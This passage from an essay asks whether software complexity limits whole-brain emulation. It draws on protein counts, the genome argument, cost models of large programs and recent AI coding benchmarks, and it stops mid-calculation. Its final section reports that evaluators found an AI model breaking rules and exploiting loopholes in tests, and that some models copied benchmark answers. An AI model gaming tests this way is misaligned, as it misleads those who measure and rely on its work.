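One objection to Seung's proposal, in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, is that a neuron's membrane probably contains at least dozens of very different kinds of protein that change how the cell processes information, and that a scan must therefore measure the density of each kind all over the cell. A few dozen more kinds of protein would add little to the program, but measuring them across 86 billion neurons would add an enormous amount to the scan.

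### Trading insight for computing power

The number of kinds depends on the level of emulation, and so does what the builders need to know. To build a coarse model of a memory region, they would have to discover how the region stores memories and write that as an algorithm. A model of the region's neurons would need far more computing power. But with the right rules for changing synapses, it would store memories without anyone having written that algorithm, so more hardware can replace some of the insight.

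The roadmap contains enough figures to test how far this goes.

| Level | Some of the kinds to describe | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| 4, spiking neurons | Up to 10,000 types of neuron | 10¹⁸ |
| 5, electrical state of the membrane | Ion channels from at least 143 genes in the voltage-gated family alone, perhaps with ten times as many variants | 10²² |
| 6, chemical concentrations | About 10 major neurotransmitters and more than 200 neuromodulators, which adjust how neurons respond | 10²⁵ |
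| 7, proteins | Up to 35,000 types of signalling protein | 10²⁶ |
| 8, states of protein complexes | Each protein in each of its altered forms | 10²⁷ |
| 10, single molecules | Individual molecules and their movements | 10⁴³ |

The figure of 35,000 is an upper limit. About 4,181 human genes appeared to code for receptors, ion channels and other molecules involved in signalling and regulation. Sandberg and Bostrom scaled this up by 1.4 to allow for genes of unknown function, and they cited an average of three to six proteins per gene:

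4,181 × 1.4 × 6 ≈ 35,000.

At first sight this is bad for the idea that finer models need simpler rules. However, chemical models usually rely on the law of mass action. When molecules A and B combine, the speed of the reaction is

rate = k × [A] × [B],

where the brackets stand for concentrations and k is a constant for that reaction. One routine can apply this law to every reaction, and each new reaction adds a row to a table. The roadmap quotes an estimate of 650,000 interactions between human proteins. At 50 bytes a row, the whole table would take about 33 million bytes.

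That table does not fit neatly into the fourfold division into code, model data, computing power and knowledge. Programmers would not write it, and a scan of one person's brain would not supply it, because a scan shows where molecules are but not how fast they react. Experimenters would have to measure its constants, and the same values could be used for everyone's brain. The many kinds of protein therefore add far more to the required knowledge than to the required code.

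The single routine relies on mass action, which assumes that molecules drift freely and collide at random, but many proteins in a real cell are anchored to surfaces or confined to compartments. Adjusted equations can partly account for this. Proteins also change form when other molecules attach to them. A protein with 20 attachment sites, each full or empty, has 2²⁰, or about a million, possible forms. Sandberg and Bostrom warn that such a combinatorial explosion might force the program to store data for every protein molecule separately. Even then, the program would need 20 rules rather than a million if the sites acted independently, and more if they affected one another.

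Researchers have identified about 200 chemical species involved in changing the strength of synapses, but Sandberg and Bostrom note that many of them may be parallel ways of performing a few core functions, such as starting a change and then maintaining it. If so, an emulation could use a short model of those functions instead of simulating the full chemical network.

The physicist Richard Jones took the opposite view, that the molecule is the basic unit of biological information processing. Hanson answered in *Reply to Jones on Ems* that the same could be said of bones, muscles and lungs, and that engineers have built working replacements for many organs while ignoring their molecules. He added that the randomness of molecular events, which Jones had also stressed, is easy to emulate. He is right about the randomness, but his comparison with other organs has the same weakness as the artificial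 ear example, because engineers knew what each organ was for.

The number of kinds falls again at the finest levels, where a program that calculates forces between atoms can treat every protein with one short list of atom and bond types. But the roadmap estimates that a single-molecule model would need 10⁴³ operations per second, 10¹⁸ times as many as level 6. If hardware doubled in power every year, closing that gap would take 60 years. In the more practical range between levels 5 and 8, builders can do without a theory of what each brain region computes, but they need a huge catalogue of molecules and reaction speeds.

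### Kurzweil's genome argument

Kurzweil responded to the notion that a system comparable to the brain would take "trillions of lines of code" by pointing out that the instructions for growing a brain are quite short.

The human genome has about 3.2 billion letters. Each is one of four, so it takes two bits, and the whole genome takes 800 million bytes. Much of it is repetition. One sequence, ALU, occurs hundreds of thousands of times. In 2001 Kurzweil calculated that 23 million bytes of useful information remained once the repeats were gone, less than the size of Microsoft Word. By 2010 he had raised the figure to about 50 million. At 50 bytes to a line of code,

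50 million bytes ÷ 50 bytes per line = 1 million lines.

The 2001 figure gives 460,000 lines. Even the uncompressed genome comes to only 16 million lines, so the argument against trillions of lines holds however well the genome compresses.

Kurzweil estimated that a description of an adult brain's connections alone would hold a million times as much information as the genome. In his account, the genome specifies processes that start with partly random wiring, which organises itself as the person encounters the world.

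In *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* (August 2010), the biologist PZ Myers objected that the information in a seed does not limit the complexity of the process it starts, because later activities and interactions add more. He wrote that nobody could count the transistors in an Intel processor and conclude that operating systems and computer games must be simple. He also attacked Kurzweil's claim that the cortex repeats one module about a billion times. Pyramidal neurons, common in the cortex, share a general form, but each is unique, and the genome does not specify the differences.

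The neurologist Steven Novella (2010), in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity*, focused on Kurzweil's claim that the genome limits the information in a brain "prior to the brain's interaction with its environment". He replied that no such brain exists. The visual cortex needs visual stimulation to develop, the motor system needs use against gravity, and the language areas need to hear language. Novella agreed that the brain repeats modules, but said each repetition has a new and meaningful pattern of connections to the rest of the brain and the body.

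Information theory helps to sort out these objections. It measures the complexity of a thing by the length of the shortest program that would produce it. A few lines of code can print a billion digits of pi, so a long and intricate process adds almost no information as long as it follows fixed rules. It adds information when something comes in from outside or when chance intervenes. For an adult brain the bound is therefore roughly

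brain ≤ genome + machinery that reads the genome + experience + chance.

Myers and Novella were right that Kurzweil's figure covers only the first term. But most of what they said he left out comes from experience and chance, whose results are present in the adult brain. Learning has altered its synapses, and accidents of growth have given each pyramidal neuron its shape. A detailed enough scan would record both as model data. Likewise, the games in Myers's example are missing from the processor because people wrote them elsewhere, but someone copying a computer with the games installed would copy them too. The objections are stronger against Kurzweil's own plan, which was to work out the brain's general methods and program them.

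A genome does nothing without a living cell to read it, and it does not describe the chemistry that makes its products work. The gene for a sodium channel, a pore that helps a neuron to fire, encodes about 2,000 amino acids in roughly 1,500 bytes. It does not describe how the finished channel opens and closes, which is determined by physics and the rest of the cell. Kurzweil's million lines are like a short program that calls on an enormous library of routines nobody has written down.

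A scan cannot fill this gap, because it records a single moment. It might show how many sodium channels a neuron has, but not how quickly they open. Experimenters have to measure that, but the resulting rule can be short. In 1952, Hodgkin and Huxley published equations that reproduce the firing of a nerve fibre from the behaviour of its channels. The equations fit on a page, although working out a single impulse took eight hours on a hand-cranked calculator.

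The genome argument thus gives a poor estimate of the program's length. The genome leaves out rules that the program needs and includes genes it doesn't need, such as those for kidneys and skin. Even if a short description exists, programmers may not be able to find it. The argument works better as a limit on K, because a genome with about 20,000 protein-coding genes has little room to specify millions of unrelated mechanisms.

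### Byrnes's case for reverse engineering

Steven Byrnes (2023), in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, uses the genome in the same way, though he rejects the little-understanding hypothesis. Byrnes, who studies the brain for its bearing on artificial intelligence, was disputing a view he associated with Hanson. On that view, researchers scan a human brain, measure how each kind of neuron turns inputs into outputs, combine this with the wiring, and run the result. Byrnes supports the scanning, but he thinks researchers must work out what the brain's circuits do and how before they run an emulation.

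Byrnes imagines the source code that each method would produce. Without reverse engineering, it would read like an endless list, in which neuron 782384364 has certain properties and connects to certain other neurons through certain types of synapse. This list is model data, which translation software would produce. With reverse engineering, the code would resemble a complicated machine-learning program, with readable algorithms and learned values taken from the scan. Byrnes prefers reverse engineering, which needs more code written by people who understand it but may need much less computing power.

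Byrnes's main theoretical argument compares two numbers. N is the number of low-level things, such as types of neuron, that researchers must describe to emulate a brain without reverse-engineering it. M is the number of functional components they must understand if they do reverse-engineer it. Byrnes suspects that N and M are about equal, because the low-level parts are as varied as the circuits built from them. Supporters of emulation without reverse engineering may assume instead that N is far smaller than M, because evolution built a great variety of circuits from a few standard parts. Byrnes doubts that M exceeds the low thousands, because the genes have to specify the design of the brain and everything else in the body.

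If he is right on both counts, N is also at most a few thousand, which falls in the middle of the table of code sizes above. His pessimism is therefore compatible with a program of ordinary length. He is worried about how hard it is to describe each part correctly.

Several of his examples come from the hypothalamus and nearby regions. While a mother suckles her young, her oxytocin neurons fire in synchronised bursts every few minutes, which makes the milk flow. No synapses or electrical junctions link these cells. Physiologists took about twenty years to build an explanation, even though they knew exactly which behaviour they were trying to explain. A computer model reproduced the bursts in 2008. In the model, the cells release oxytocin and other substances from their dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals, and these substances spread through the surrounding fluid.

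Another example is taste aversion. People and animals learn to avoid a food if nausea follows hours later, but not if it follows within minutes or after several days. A 2015 study traced this to two molecular processes in the cortex that begin 15 to 30 minutes after a new taste, one ending after about three hours and the other after about eight. An experimenter who assumed that a neuron's behaviour depends only on the last few seconds would not be able to make sense of the data. Byrnes also describes receptors that trigger chains of reactions inside the cell. These reactions can change the activity of the cell's genes or its rules for learning over almost any length of time.

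He quotes a book on the stomatogastric ganglion, a group of about 30 neurons that controls stomach movements in lobsters and crabs, though he had not checked the book's account. Researchers have known the ganglion's wiring for decades and have modelled it extensively, but they cannot fully explain how it works. Sandberg and Bostrom list it among the few systems whose models are not far simpler than the systems themselves.

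Finding the mechanism was the slow step in these cases. Adding it to a simulation engine afterwards would take something like a rule for diffusion or a variable that decays over eight hours. The roadmap similarly estimates that short-term changes in synaptic strength usually need one to three extra variables per synapse. But in an earlier essay, *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, Byrnes suggests that evolution may have solved some problems with hundreds of interacting components that have no simpler description. If many cells work like that, r could be far higher than 1,000 lines.

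Hanson does not seem to have answered Byrnes directly, but *Brains Simpler Than Brain Cells?* gives his side of the disagreement. He argues that ordinary artificial intelligence has to find a substitute for everything useful that a whole brain does, while emulation needs a substitute only for what cells do for the brain. Much of a cell's complexity serves to reproduce the cell and fight off infection, and a model can omit that part. In the parts of the brain that researchers have emulated, mainly the first stages of sight and hearing, the cells' contribution looks simple. Hanson bets that the rest will be similar.

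Hanson and Byrnes each draw on brain regions that suit their case. Hanson cites the early stages of the senses, which pass on signals that experimenters can control and measure, while Byrnes cites the hypothalamus, which regulates the body through slow chemical signals. A fair test would model cell types from all over the brain and record how long each model had to be before it predicted the cell's behaviour. Hanson can tolerate more error than Byrnes, since he would accept a slightly impaired worker. But he wrote in 1994 that uploads which failed on details such as the hormonal regulation of emotions would probably go mad, and hormones act through many of the mechanisms on Byrnes's list.

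Byrnes argues that when a simulation built without reverse engineering fails to behave like a brain, its builders do not know what is missing or how much it matters. A team that knows what a circuit is for can test that circuit by itself. A team without that knowledge can only compare the model with recordings from living tissue, and it may not know which differences are harmless. This is as much a problem for programming as for neuroscience, because a program of a million lines could then take far longer to correct than to write.

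## The record of large software projects

A million lines of code is a modest program by present standards, and programmers have written and maintained far longer ones. The argument's second premise is that the size of the programs people can build has a limit or grows slowly. The main evidence for it is how big those longer programs have become, what they cost, and why some projects collapsed.

### How large programs have become

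The Linux kernel, the part of the operating system that manages a computer's processor, memory and devices, passed 40 million lines in January 2025. It had passed 20 million in mid-2015 (Leemhuis, *Linux breaks through the 40 million line mark*, 2025), so it doubled in about nine and a half years. *Linux kernel source expands beyond 40 million lines* (Tom's Hardware, 2025) puts its recent growth at about 400,000 lines every two months, or 2.4 million a year. The average since 2015 was about 2.1 million a year. The kernel is therefore growing by a fairly steady number of lines each year, so its percentage growth is falling.

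Aircraft software has grown faster. Ward (2012), in *AVSI's System Architecture Virtual Integration Program*, listed 400,000 lines of code for the Airbus A310, 800,000 for the A320, two million for the A330 and A340, and four million for the Boeing 777. The trend line he fitted to these and older aircraft doubles about every four years. Fighter software follows the same pattern. According to *About SAVI*, a page from the aerospace research consortium AVSI, the American F-35 has about 175 times as much code as the older F-16.

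Google keeps most of its software in a single repository, which held about two billion lines of code in nine million files when Potvin and Levenberg described it in *Why Google Stores Billions of Lines of Code in a Single Repository* (2016). About 25,000 developers shared it, according to slides of the same title by MacMaster, Claycomb and colleagues. Automated systems made 24,000 changes a day, and people made 16,000. The repository contains many programs, though, and nobody runs them as a single program.

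These figures show no apparent ceiling, but they support Lanier's complaint that software grows more slowly than hardware. At one doubling every four years, aircraft software grows about 180-fold in 30 years, compared with about a millionfold for hardware at the rate Lanier gave.

Records of large software projects describe only the programs that people wanted. More than half of the Linux kernel consists of drivers, the code that operates particular devices, and the kernel grows largely because manufacturers keep producing new devices. Its growth rate is therefore a poor guide to how large a kernel programmers could write if somebody needed one.

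### Why lines of code is a poor measure

Line counts for the Linux kernel vary by source and method. OSTechNix measured the first test release of Linux 7.2 and got 42.58 million lines with tools that recognise programming languages, but 43.18 million by counting every line in every file. In April 2026, a headline on the news site Phoronix still put the kernel short of 40 million lines. Teo (2026) forwarded that headline to the kernel's developers in *The Linux Kernel Tree About To Hit 40 Million Lines*.

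According to the same headline, the driver for AMD's graphics chips alone had more than six million lines. Much of that driver is lists of hardware addresses that AMD generates automatically. These are closer to data than to code, and they raise the line count without adding many rules that a programmer has to understand.

A program's length also depends on the language and the programmer. One line in a high-level language can do the work of several in machine language. Merging repeated code into one routine, the habit Brooks described, makes a program both shorter and better. Lines of code remain a popular measure because they are easy to count, and AVSI argues that they correlate strongly with other kinds of complexity. They are most useful for comparing similar programs written in similar ways, such as the software of successive airliners, and much less useful for comparing an airliner's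 software with a brain simulator.

### How effort grows with size

Barry Boehm, an American software engineer, published the best-known formula for the labour of writing a program in *Software Engineering Economics* (1981). He named it the Constructive Cost Model, or COCOMO. Its basic version is

effort = a × (thousands of lines)^b,

with effort in person-months. For the most demanding class of project, software that has to fit tight constraints from hardware, regulations and existing procedures, Boehm set a = 3.6 and b = 1.2. Because b is greater than one, effort grows faster than length. Ten times the lines takes 10^1.2, or about 16, times the effort.

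For a million lines the calculation is

3.6 × 1,000^1.2 ≈ 3.6 × 3,981 ≈ 14,300 person-months,

or about 1,200 person-years. A second formula of Boehm's estimates how long such a project takes, as 2.5 × effort^0.32 months.

| Lines of code | Person-years | Lines per person-month | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,200 | 70 | 4.5 years |
| 10 million | 19,000 | 44 | 11 years |
| 100 million | 300,000 | 28 | 26 years |

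Only the first row is close to Boehm's evidence. He fitted the formula to 63 projects from the 1960s and 1970s, which ran from about 2,000 lines to a little over a million, and all but one had fewer than 500,000. The program in the second row is almost nine times as long as his largest project, and the one in the third is almost 90 times as long. The choice of constants also matters more as programs get longer. With the values Boehm gave for small teams on familiar work (a = 2.4, b = 1.05), a million lines takes about a quarter of the effort in the table, and 100 million lines takes about an eighth.

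The formula can greatly overestimate effort when applied to a large collection of code such as Google's repository. If the repository's two billion lines are treated as a single program, the formula gives about 11 million person-years. All 25,000 developers would have put in only 450,000 even if they had worked at Google for the repository's whole 18-year history. Part of the difference arises because the two billion lines do not all interact. If they are treated as 20,000 separate programs of 100,000 lines each, the formula gives a total of 1.5 million person-years, which is about a seventh of the first estimate but still too high. The extra effort in large programs comes mainly from parts that depend on one another, so a design that keeps the parts independent avoids much of it.

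Under a power law of this kind, a program of any size has a finite cost, so only a fixed budget limits its size. A sponsor with ten times the money can buy 6.8 times as many lines of code.

### Overruns and cancellations

A cost formula leaves out the risk that a project goes wrong. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022) collected data on 5,392 projects completed between 2002 and 2014 for *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, the largest open analysis of that risk. About half the projects came from companies and half from American federal agencies. The researchers could calculate the ratio of actual to estimated cost for 4,677 of them.

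The median ratio was 1.0, so the typical project cost about what its planners had estimated. The mean was 1.8, because a small number of projects cost many times their estimates. The worst was a minor customisation job budgeted at $1,500 that cost $425,000. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2023) specified in a later *Author's clarification* that 1,870 projects went over their estimates and that 495 of those, about one in nine of all projects, cost more than twice their estimates.

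Above a ratio of two, the overruns followed a power law, in which the number of cases falls off much more slowly than in a bell curve. The fitted density falls as the ratio raised to the power −2.3, so among projects that had already doubled in cost,

P(ratio > x) = (x/2)^(−1.3).

About 12% of these projects should therefore exceed ten times their estimates, and the actual share was higher. A distribution like this has an average but no finite variance, so a manager who assumes a normal distribution will badly underestimate the worst cases.

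Larger projects did not have noticeably worse relative overruns, which is the result most relevant to a ceiling. The researchers divided the projects into three equal groups by estimated cost and found no significant difference in the tails of their overruns. They also found no significant change in overruns over the 13 years. However, the data are weak on very large projects, since the median estimate was only $0.7 million. The data also exclude every project that its sponsors terminated, which is the kind of project a ceiling would produce. Finally, an overrun measures cost against a forecast, so a big system that planners correctly expect to be very expensive shows no overrun.

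Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggested that the heavy tail comes from dependence between components. They simulated projects with 300 components, of which about half had no dependants, one had 75 and another had 25. In each of 5,000 runs, one random component went over budget and passed the same overrun to every component that depended on it, directly or indirectly. The resulting project costs were consistent with a power law, though only just (p = 0.07). The simulation shows that the explanation is possible but not that it is true, because the researchers built very uneven dependence into the model and assumed that overruns are passed on in full.

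The usual source on cancelled projects is Capers Jones, an American consultant who compiled records from his clients. In the 1990s he reported that sponsors cancelled about 20% of projects of 1,000 function points, a measure of what a program does for its users. The share rose to 48% at 10,000 function points and 65% at 100,000, which might be five to ten million lines of code in the languages of the time. These figures suggest that risk rises steeply with size, but that there is no absolute limit below 100,000 function points, since about a third of projects that large were still completed. Other researchers cannot easily check the figures because the underlying records are private.

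The most quoted failure rates come from the Standish Group, an American research firm. O'Reilly's *Why Projects Fail* cites the firm's finding that over half of software projects are cancelled or run more than 100% late. Jaquith (2025), in *Reducing IT Project Risk*, told a Michigan legislative subcommittee that only 11% of government software contracts above $6 million succeed on cost, schedule and performance, a figure his slides appear to take from Standish. Eveleens and Verhoef (2010) argued that Standish's results are close to meaningless. Standish counts a project as a success only if it meets its original estimates of cost, time and features, so companies that pad their estimates score better than those that estimate boldly. Standish also keeps its data private. In Flyvbjerg and colleagues' sample, only 40% of projects went over budget, which suggests how much such rates depend on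 the sample and the definition.

### Projects that their sponsors gave up

In 1981 the US Federal Aviation Administration began looking into replacing its ageing air-traffic-control system. The project that followed, the Advanced Automation System, is one of the failures Vinge mentioned in his talk. When the agency gave up in 1994, it had spent more than $2.6 billion, the predicted cost had tripled, and delivery had slipped by several years, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Why Software Fails*. The failure delayed the replacement by decades but did not prevent it. A later program called ERAM took over tracking high-altitude flights and had reached all 20 of the agency's regional centres by 2015.

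*Trillions Spent and Big Software Projects Are Still Failing* (IEEE Spectrum, 2025), by Robert Charette, describes more recent cases. Australia planned to spend AU$480.5 million on modernising its business registers. The government cancelled the programme after it had spent AU$530 million and a review estimated that finishing would take five more years and bring the total cost to AU$2.8 billion. In 2019, Minnesota abandoned a vehicle licensing system budgeted at $41 million after spending $100 million on it, because officials judged it too hard to fix.

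The Australian reviewers gave a cost and a date for finishing the registers. The government decided that the registers were not worth the money, which does not show that they were impossible to build. Minnesota's verdict sounds more like evidence of a limit on software complexity, but a state's vehicle licensing system is not close to the most complex software that programmers can build.

Charette gives more detail on Canada's Phoenix payroll system, which replaced the federal civil service's pay system and went live in April 2016. Its developers had to adapt a commercial payroll package to 80,000 pay rules from 105 collective agreements, and to build 34 connections to personnel systems in 101 agencies and departments. They tried to do this for less than 60% of what the vendor had proposed. To save money, they postponed or removed important payroll functions, reduced testing and skipped a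 pilot.

Phoenix, the Canadian government's payroll system, has paid about 70% of its 430,000 recipients the wrong amount at some point. In March 2025, nearly nine years after its launch, more than 349,000 errors were still uncorrected. Its budget was CA$310 million, but it has cost taxpayers over CA$5.1 billion. It was the government's second attempt at a new payroll system, after the first failed in 1995.

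Charette concludes that success rates have not improved much in 20 years, even though annual global IT spending has more than tripled in real terms, from $1.7 trillion to $5.6 trillion. He blames management for most of the failures and writes that it is extremely hard to find a failed project that was professionally managed. O'Reilly's *Why Projects Fail* likewise holds that technical problems are rarely decisive.

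If large software projects fail because of bad management, their failures are weak evidence of what programmers could build under good management. But people tend to judge management by its results, so a failed project will almost always look badly run afterwards. Bad management and excessive complexity may also often be the same problem, because much of the difficulty of a large program lies in coordinating many people and many interacting parts, which is a manager's job. Charette lists an inability to handle complexity among the common causes of failure.

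The usual remedy is to make projects smaller. *Ending the IT Megaproject Curse* (2026), a memo from the Canadian policy institute IRPP, proposes spending caps that would force federal departments to break up large projects. Linux and Google's repository grew in roughly this way, as developers added pieces over decades to something that already worked. The Advanced Automation System and Phoenix each had to replace a working system with a complete new one.

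### The aircraft industry's affordability limit

Aerospace engineers have come closest to quantifying a limit on software projects. In 2009 Feiler, Hansson and colleagues warned in *System Architecture Virtual Integration* that developing safe new aircraft was reaching the limit of what manufacturers could afford. They reported on SAVI, a programme that Boeing, Airbus, Lockheed Martin and others ran through the AVSI consortium. They expected aircraft to need 27 million lines of code by 2014, at a cost of more than $10 billion.

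Ward's slides from 2012 mark 27 million lines as an "assumed affordability limit". It was an assumption because no manufacturer had tried to write that much aircraft software and failed. The programme computed the cost with COCOMO II, a later version of Boehm's model, and judged it to be more than the industry would pay. Boehm's original formula gives a similar result of about 62,000 person-years, which comes to about $10 billion at $160,000 per person-year, a plausible cost for an engineer. The limit therefore rests on a cost model and a guess about budgets. The consortium also had a reason to stress the failings of existing aircraft design methods, because it was promoting a new one.

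The date seems to have been too early. Nine years after the first warning, Carnegie Mellon University's *Architecture-Centric Virtual Integration Practice with AADL* (2018) still described aviation systems as "reaching" an affordability limit.

The trend behind the warning is better founded. If code doubles every four years and b is 1.2, effort multiplies by 2.3 in that time. Kurzweil's doubling of productivity every six years would offset a factor of 1.6, so the labour needed for each new generation of aircraft would still rise by about 45% every four years. AVSI estimates that the F-35's software took 300 times the effort of the F-16's for 175 times the code, which implies a lower exponent of b = 1.1. The F-35 is also an example of rising costs. According to Charette, its Block 4 upgrade, which involves both software and hardware, has slipped from 2026 to 2031 at the earliest, and the cost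 has risen from $10.5 billion to at least $16.5 billion. The air forces that fly the F-35 have not abandoned the upgrade.

SAVI's engineers traced much of the expense to errors found late. By their figures, developers introduce 70% of faults early in a project but catch 80% of them only when they put the parts together for testing or later, when a repair costs at least 16 times as much. Many of these faults are mismatches between parts from different suppliers, such as two subsystems that use different units for the same quantity. The consortium's answer was to have suppliers combine detailed models of their parts and check them against one another before anyone builds the parts.

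NASA had a similar worry at about the same time. After problems with its spacecraft software, it commissioned a study of the "accelerating growth" in that software's size and complexity (NASA, *Lessons Learned*, 2009). *NASA Study on Flight Software Complexity* (Dvorak, ed., 2009) opens with a remark by the engineer Michael Lyu that demand for complex systems has "increased more rapidly than the ability to design, implement, test, and maintain them". This is close to the second premise of the software argument, and it comes from people with direct experience. But Lyu was describing a gap between what customers want and what engineers can deliver. That gap can widen even while engineers deliver more every year, and NASA's programs were growing at an increasing rate.

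### How far an emulator resembles these projects

The table applies the cost formula to the hypothetical program lengths worked out earlier from the number of kinds of neuron. It uses Boehm's higher-cost constants and leaves out the engine code that all kinds share.

| Rules to write | Lines of code | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| 300 kinds, 100 lines each | 30,000 | 18 |
| 3,000 kinds, 100 lines each | 300,000 | 280 |
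| 3,000 kinds, 1,000 lines each | 3 million | 4,500 |
| 10,000 kinds, 1,000 lines each | 10 million | 19,000 |
| Every pair of 10,000 kinds, 100 lines each | 5 billion | 33 million |

At $160,000 a person-year, ten million lines would cost about $3 billion, not much more than the FAA lost on its abandoned system. The program would be a quarter of the length of the Linux kernel. The program in the last row would cost over $5 trillion, nearly as much as the world spends on information technology in a year. Software would therefore limit emulation in practice if each cell type needed special code for dealing with every other type, though this estimate applies the formula to a program more than 4,000 times longer than any Boehm studied.

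Phoenix is a useful model for the more expensive cases in the table. Its 80,000 rules came out of separate negotiations, and no general equation connects an overtime clause in one agreement with a holiday clause in another, so programmers had to deal with the rules one by one. Evolution also accumulates special cases in neurons, and Byrnes's examples from the hypothalamus are somewhat like Phoenix's rules. But to the extent that types of neuron differ only in the numbers fed into shared equations, the engine avoids the rule-by-rule programming that went wrong in Phoenix.

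Brain emulation also differs from most large software projects in its requirements. Jaquith's slides cite a study of $35 billion of American military software in which 46% of the systems met their written specifications but not their users' needs. Customers change their minds, and laws and organisations change while the programmers work. The brain to be emulated stays the same from the day of the scan, but the specification for emulating it is unfinished. If neuroscientists discover halfway through the project that the model needs the chemistry inside each synapse, the engine's programmers will have to redo their work, much as if a customer had changed the requirements.

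An engine can also grow the way successful large programs have. Its developers can run it first on a worm or a fly and then on a mouse, adding types of cell and channel as they go, with a working program at each stage. Phoenix could not be tested this way because there was no very small civil service with the same 80,000 rules.

The translation software, which turns brain images into model data, looks more like an ordinary large project. It has many stages that use different methods, and each stage depends on the previous one's output. A small misalignment between two image slices can break a cell's outline, and the reconstructed cell then loses some of its synapses. Errors can therefore cascade, as Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggested project costs might.

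A brain emulator may be harder to test than any project in the record. A clerk can check a payslip by hand, and engineers can compare an autopilot's behaviour with its specification, but no one has a list of the correct outputs for a human brain. A fault that appears only when the whole brain is running would resemble the expensive faults that aircraft engineers discovered late, with the added difficulty, which Byrnes pointed out, that the builders may not know what is missing. Trials on small animals would help, but they would not expose faults in the rules for cells found only in larger brains.

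## Tests of how much software AI systems can write

Boehm's cost formula, the aircraft industry's affordability limit and the record of cancelled projects all describe software that people wrote. By 2026, AI wrote most of the new code at some large software companies. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 25% in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). Agents do much of this work. They are language models that carry out a task in many steps, reading files, writing code, running it and correcting errors.

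Evidence of how large or difficult a program AI systems could write comes from graded tests, records of agents' work inside AI companies, and a few large programs that agents wrote almost unaided. The share of new lines of code that AI systems write is a poor measure of this ability.

### Single changes to existing programs

Most programming benchmarks give a model a real program and a description of something to fix or add, then run hidden tests on the result. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that OpenAI reviewed one popular benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and judged about 30% of its tasks flawed. One task's instructions specified a single space, but its hidden test required two. Other tests accepted incomplete solutions, and some models copied answers from a project's own history. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight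 months. Only roughly 70% of the tasks were judged sound, so the leading models must have passed some of the flawed ones.

FrontierCode, a benchmark from the AI coding company Cognition, sets a stricter standard. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) asked whether a project's maintainer, who decides what goes into the official version, would merge the model's change. In an earlier version of the benchmark, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the agent received a copy of an open-source project and one issue to resolve, and worked alone. Hidden tests and a checklist from the maintainers then checked whether the change worked, whether it broke anything else, and whether it followed the project's conventions. A change that failed any essential item scored zero.

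FrontierCode 2.0 appeared in October 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, scored 49.1% on it, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 42.8% and the previous Fable 32.4%, according to the same source. FrontierCode calculates both a pass rate and a score, so 49.1% doesn't necessarily mean that maintainers would accept half of the changes. Still, the best models often fail to fit new code into an old program, the part of programming Lanier complained about most. The benchmark doesn't test whether they can design a new program.

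### Research work at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, without human help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The report cautions that part of the improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over, and the Russian technology site iXBT repeats this caution in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

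The kind of work seems to matter more than its length. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, 43% of those that involved building research infrastructure, 35% of those that involved launching training, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve finished models. The last figure is the most relevant to emulation because serving code spreads a model's learned parameters across many processors and keeps those processors supplied with data, much as a simulation engine does with neurons and synapses. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

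Google DeepMind published similar figures in October with its Gemini 4 Argon model. AI wrote more than 75% of its production code, yet about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. According to iXBT's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), the share of changes that staff handed over completely to AI rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September, and people checked every change before release. An agent can therefore write most of a change that it could not have completed alone.

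An OpenAI survey gives a rough idea of what this help is worth. Asked what they would trade to keep the best coding agents for three months, the research staff gave a median answer of 40% of their team's headcount. If 60% of a team with agents gets as much done as the whole team without them, agents multiply each person's output by

1/0.6 ≈ 1.7.

Brooks's formula gives the same gain if 40% of a team's work is accidental difficulty and the agents remove all of it. The answers are opinions about a hypothetical trade, and they concern AI research as a whole, which includes more than writing code. At list prices, the median researcher's use of the agents cost $2,400 a day, more than three times the daily cost of an engineer at $160,000 a year.

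### How long a task agents can finish

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. It tests models on more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that preceded GPT-6 Astra, broke the rules or exploited loopholes more than any other public model METR had tested, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Counting those attempts as failures gave a task length of about 11.3 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR regarded neither number as a robust measurement.

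Agents that exploit loopholes would be a particular problem for emulation. An agent told to make a neuron model match a set of recordings might reproduce them in a way that has nothing to do with how the neuron works. The model would then be a simulation rather than an emulation, and it might fail when given an unfamiliar input.

At a stricter success rate of 80%, the tasks AI agents can complete are much shorter in real work than on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam calculated from company data that agents reach this rate on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faulty tools. Extrapolations from METR's tasks gave lengths 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. One reason for the gap is that METR times programmers with general skills,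 while an expert who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. Another is that a computer must be able to mark benchmark tasks, and such tasks tend to be clearer than real ones.

Even 80% success on short tasks can be enough for a long project if someone or something catches the failures. Suppose a program takes 100 steps, each of which succeeds 80% of the time. Without checks, the chance that every step is right is

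0.8¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁰,

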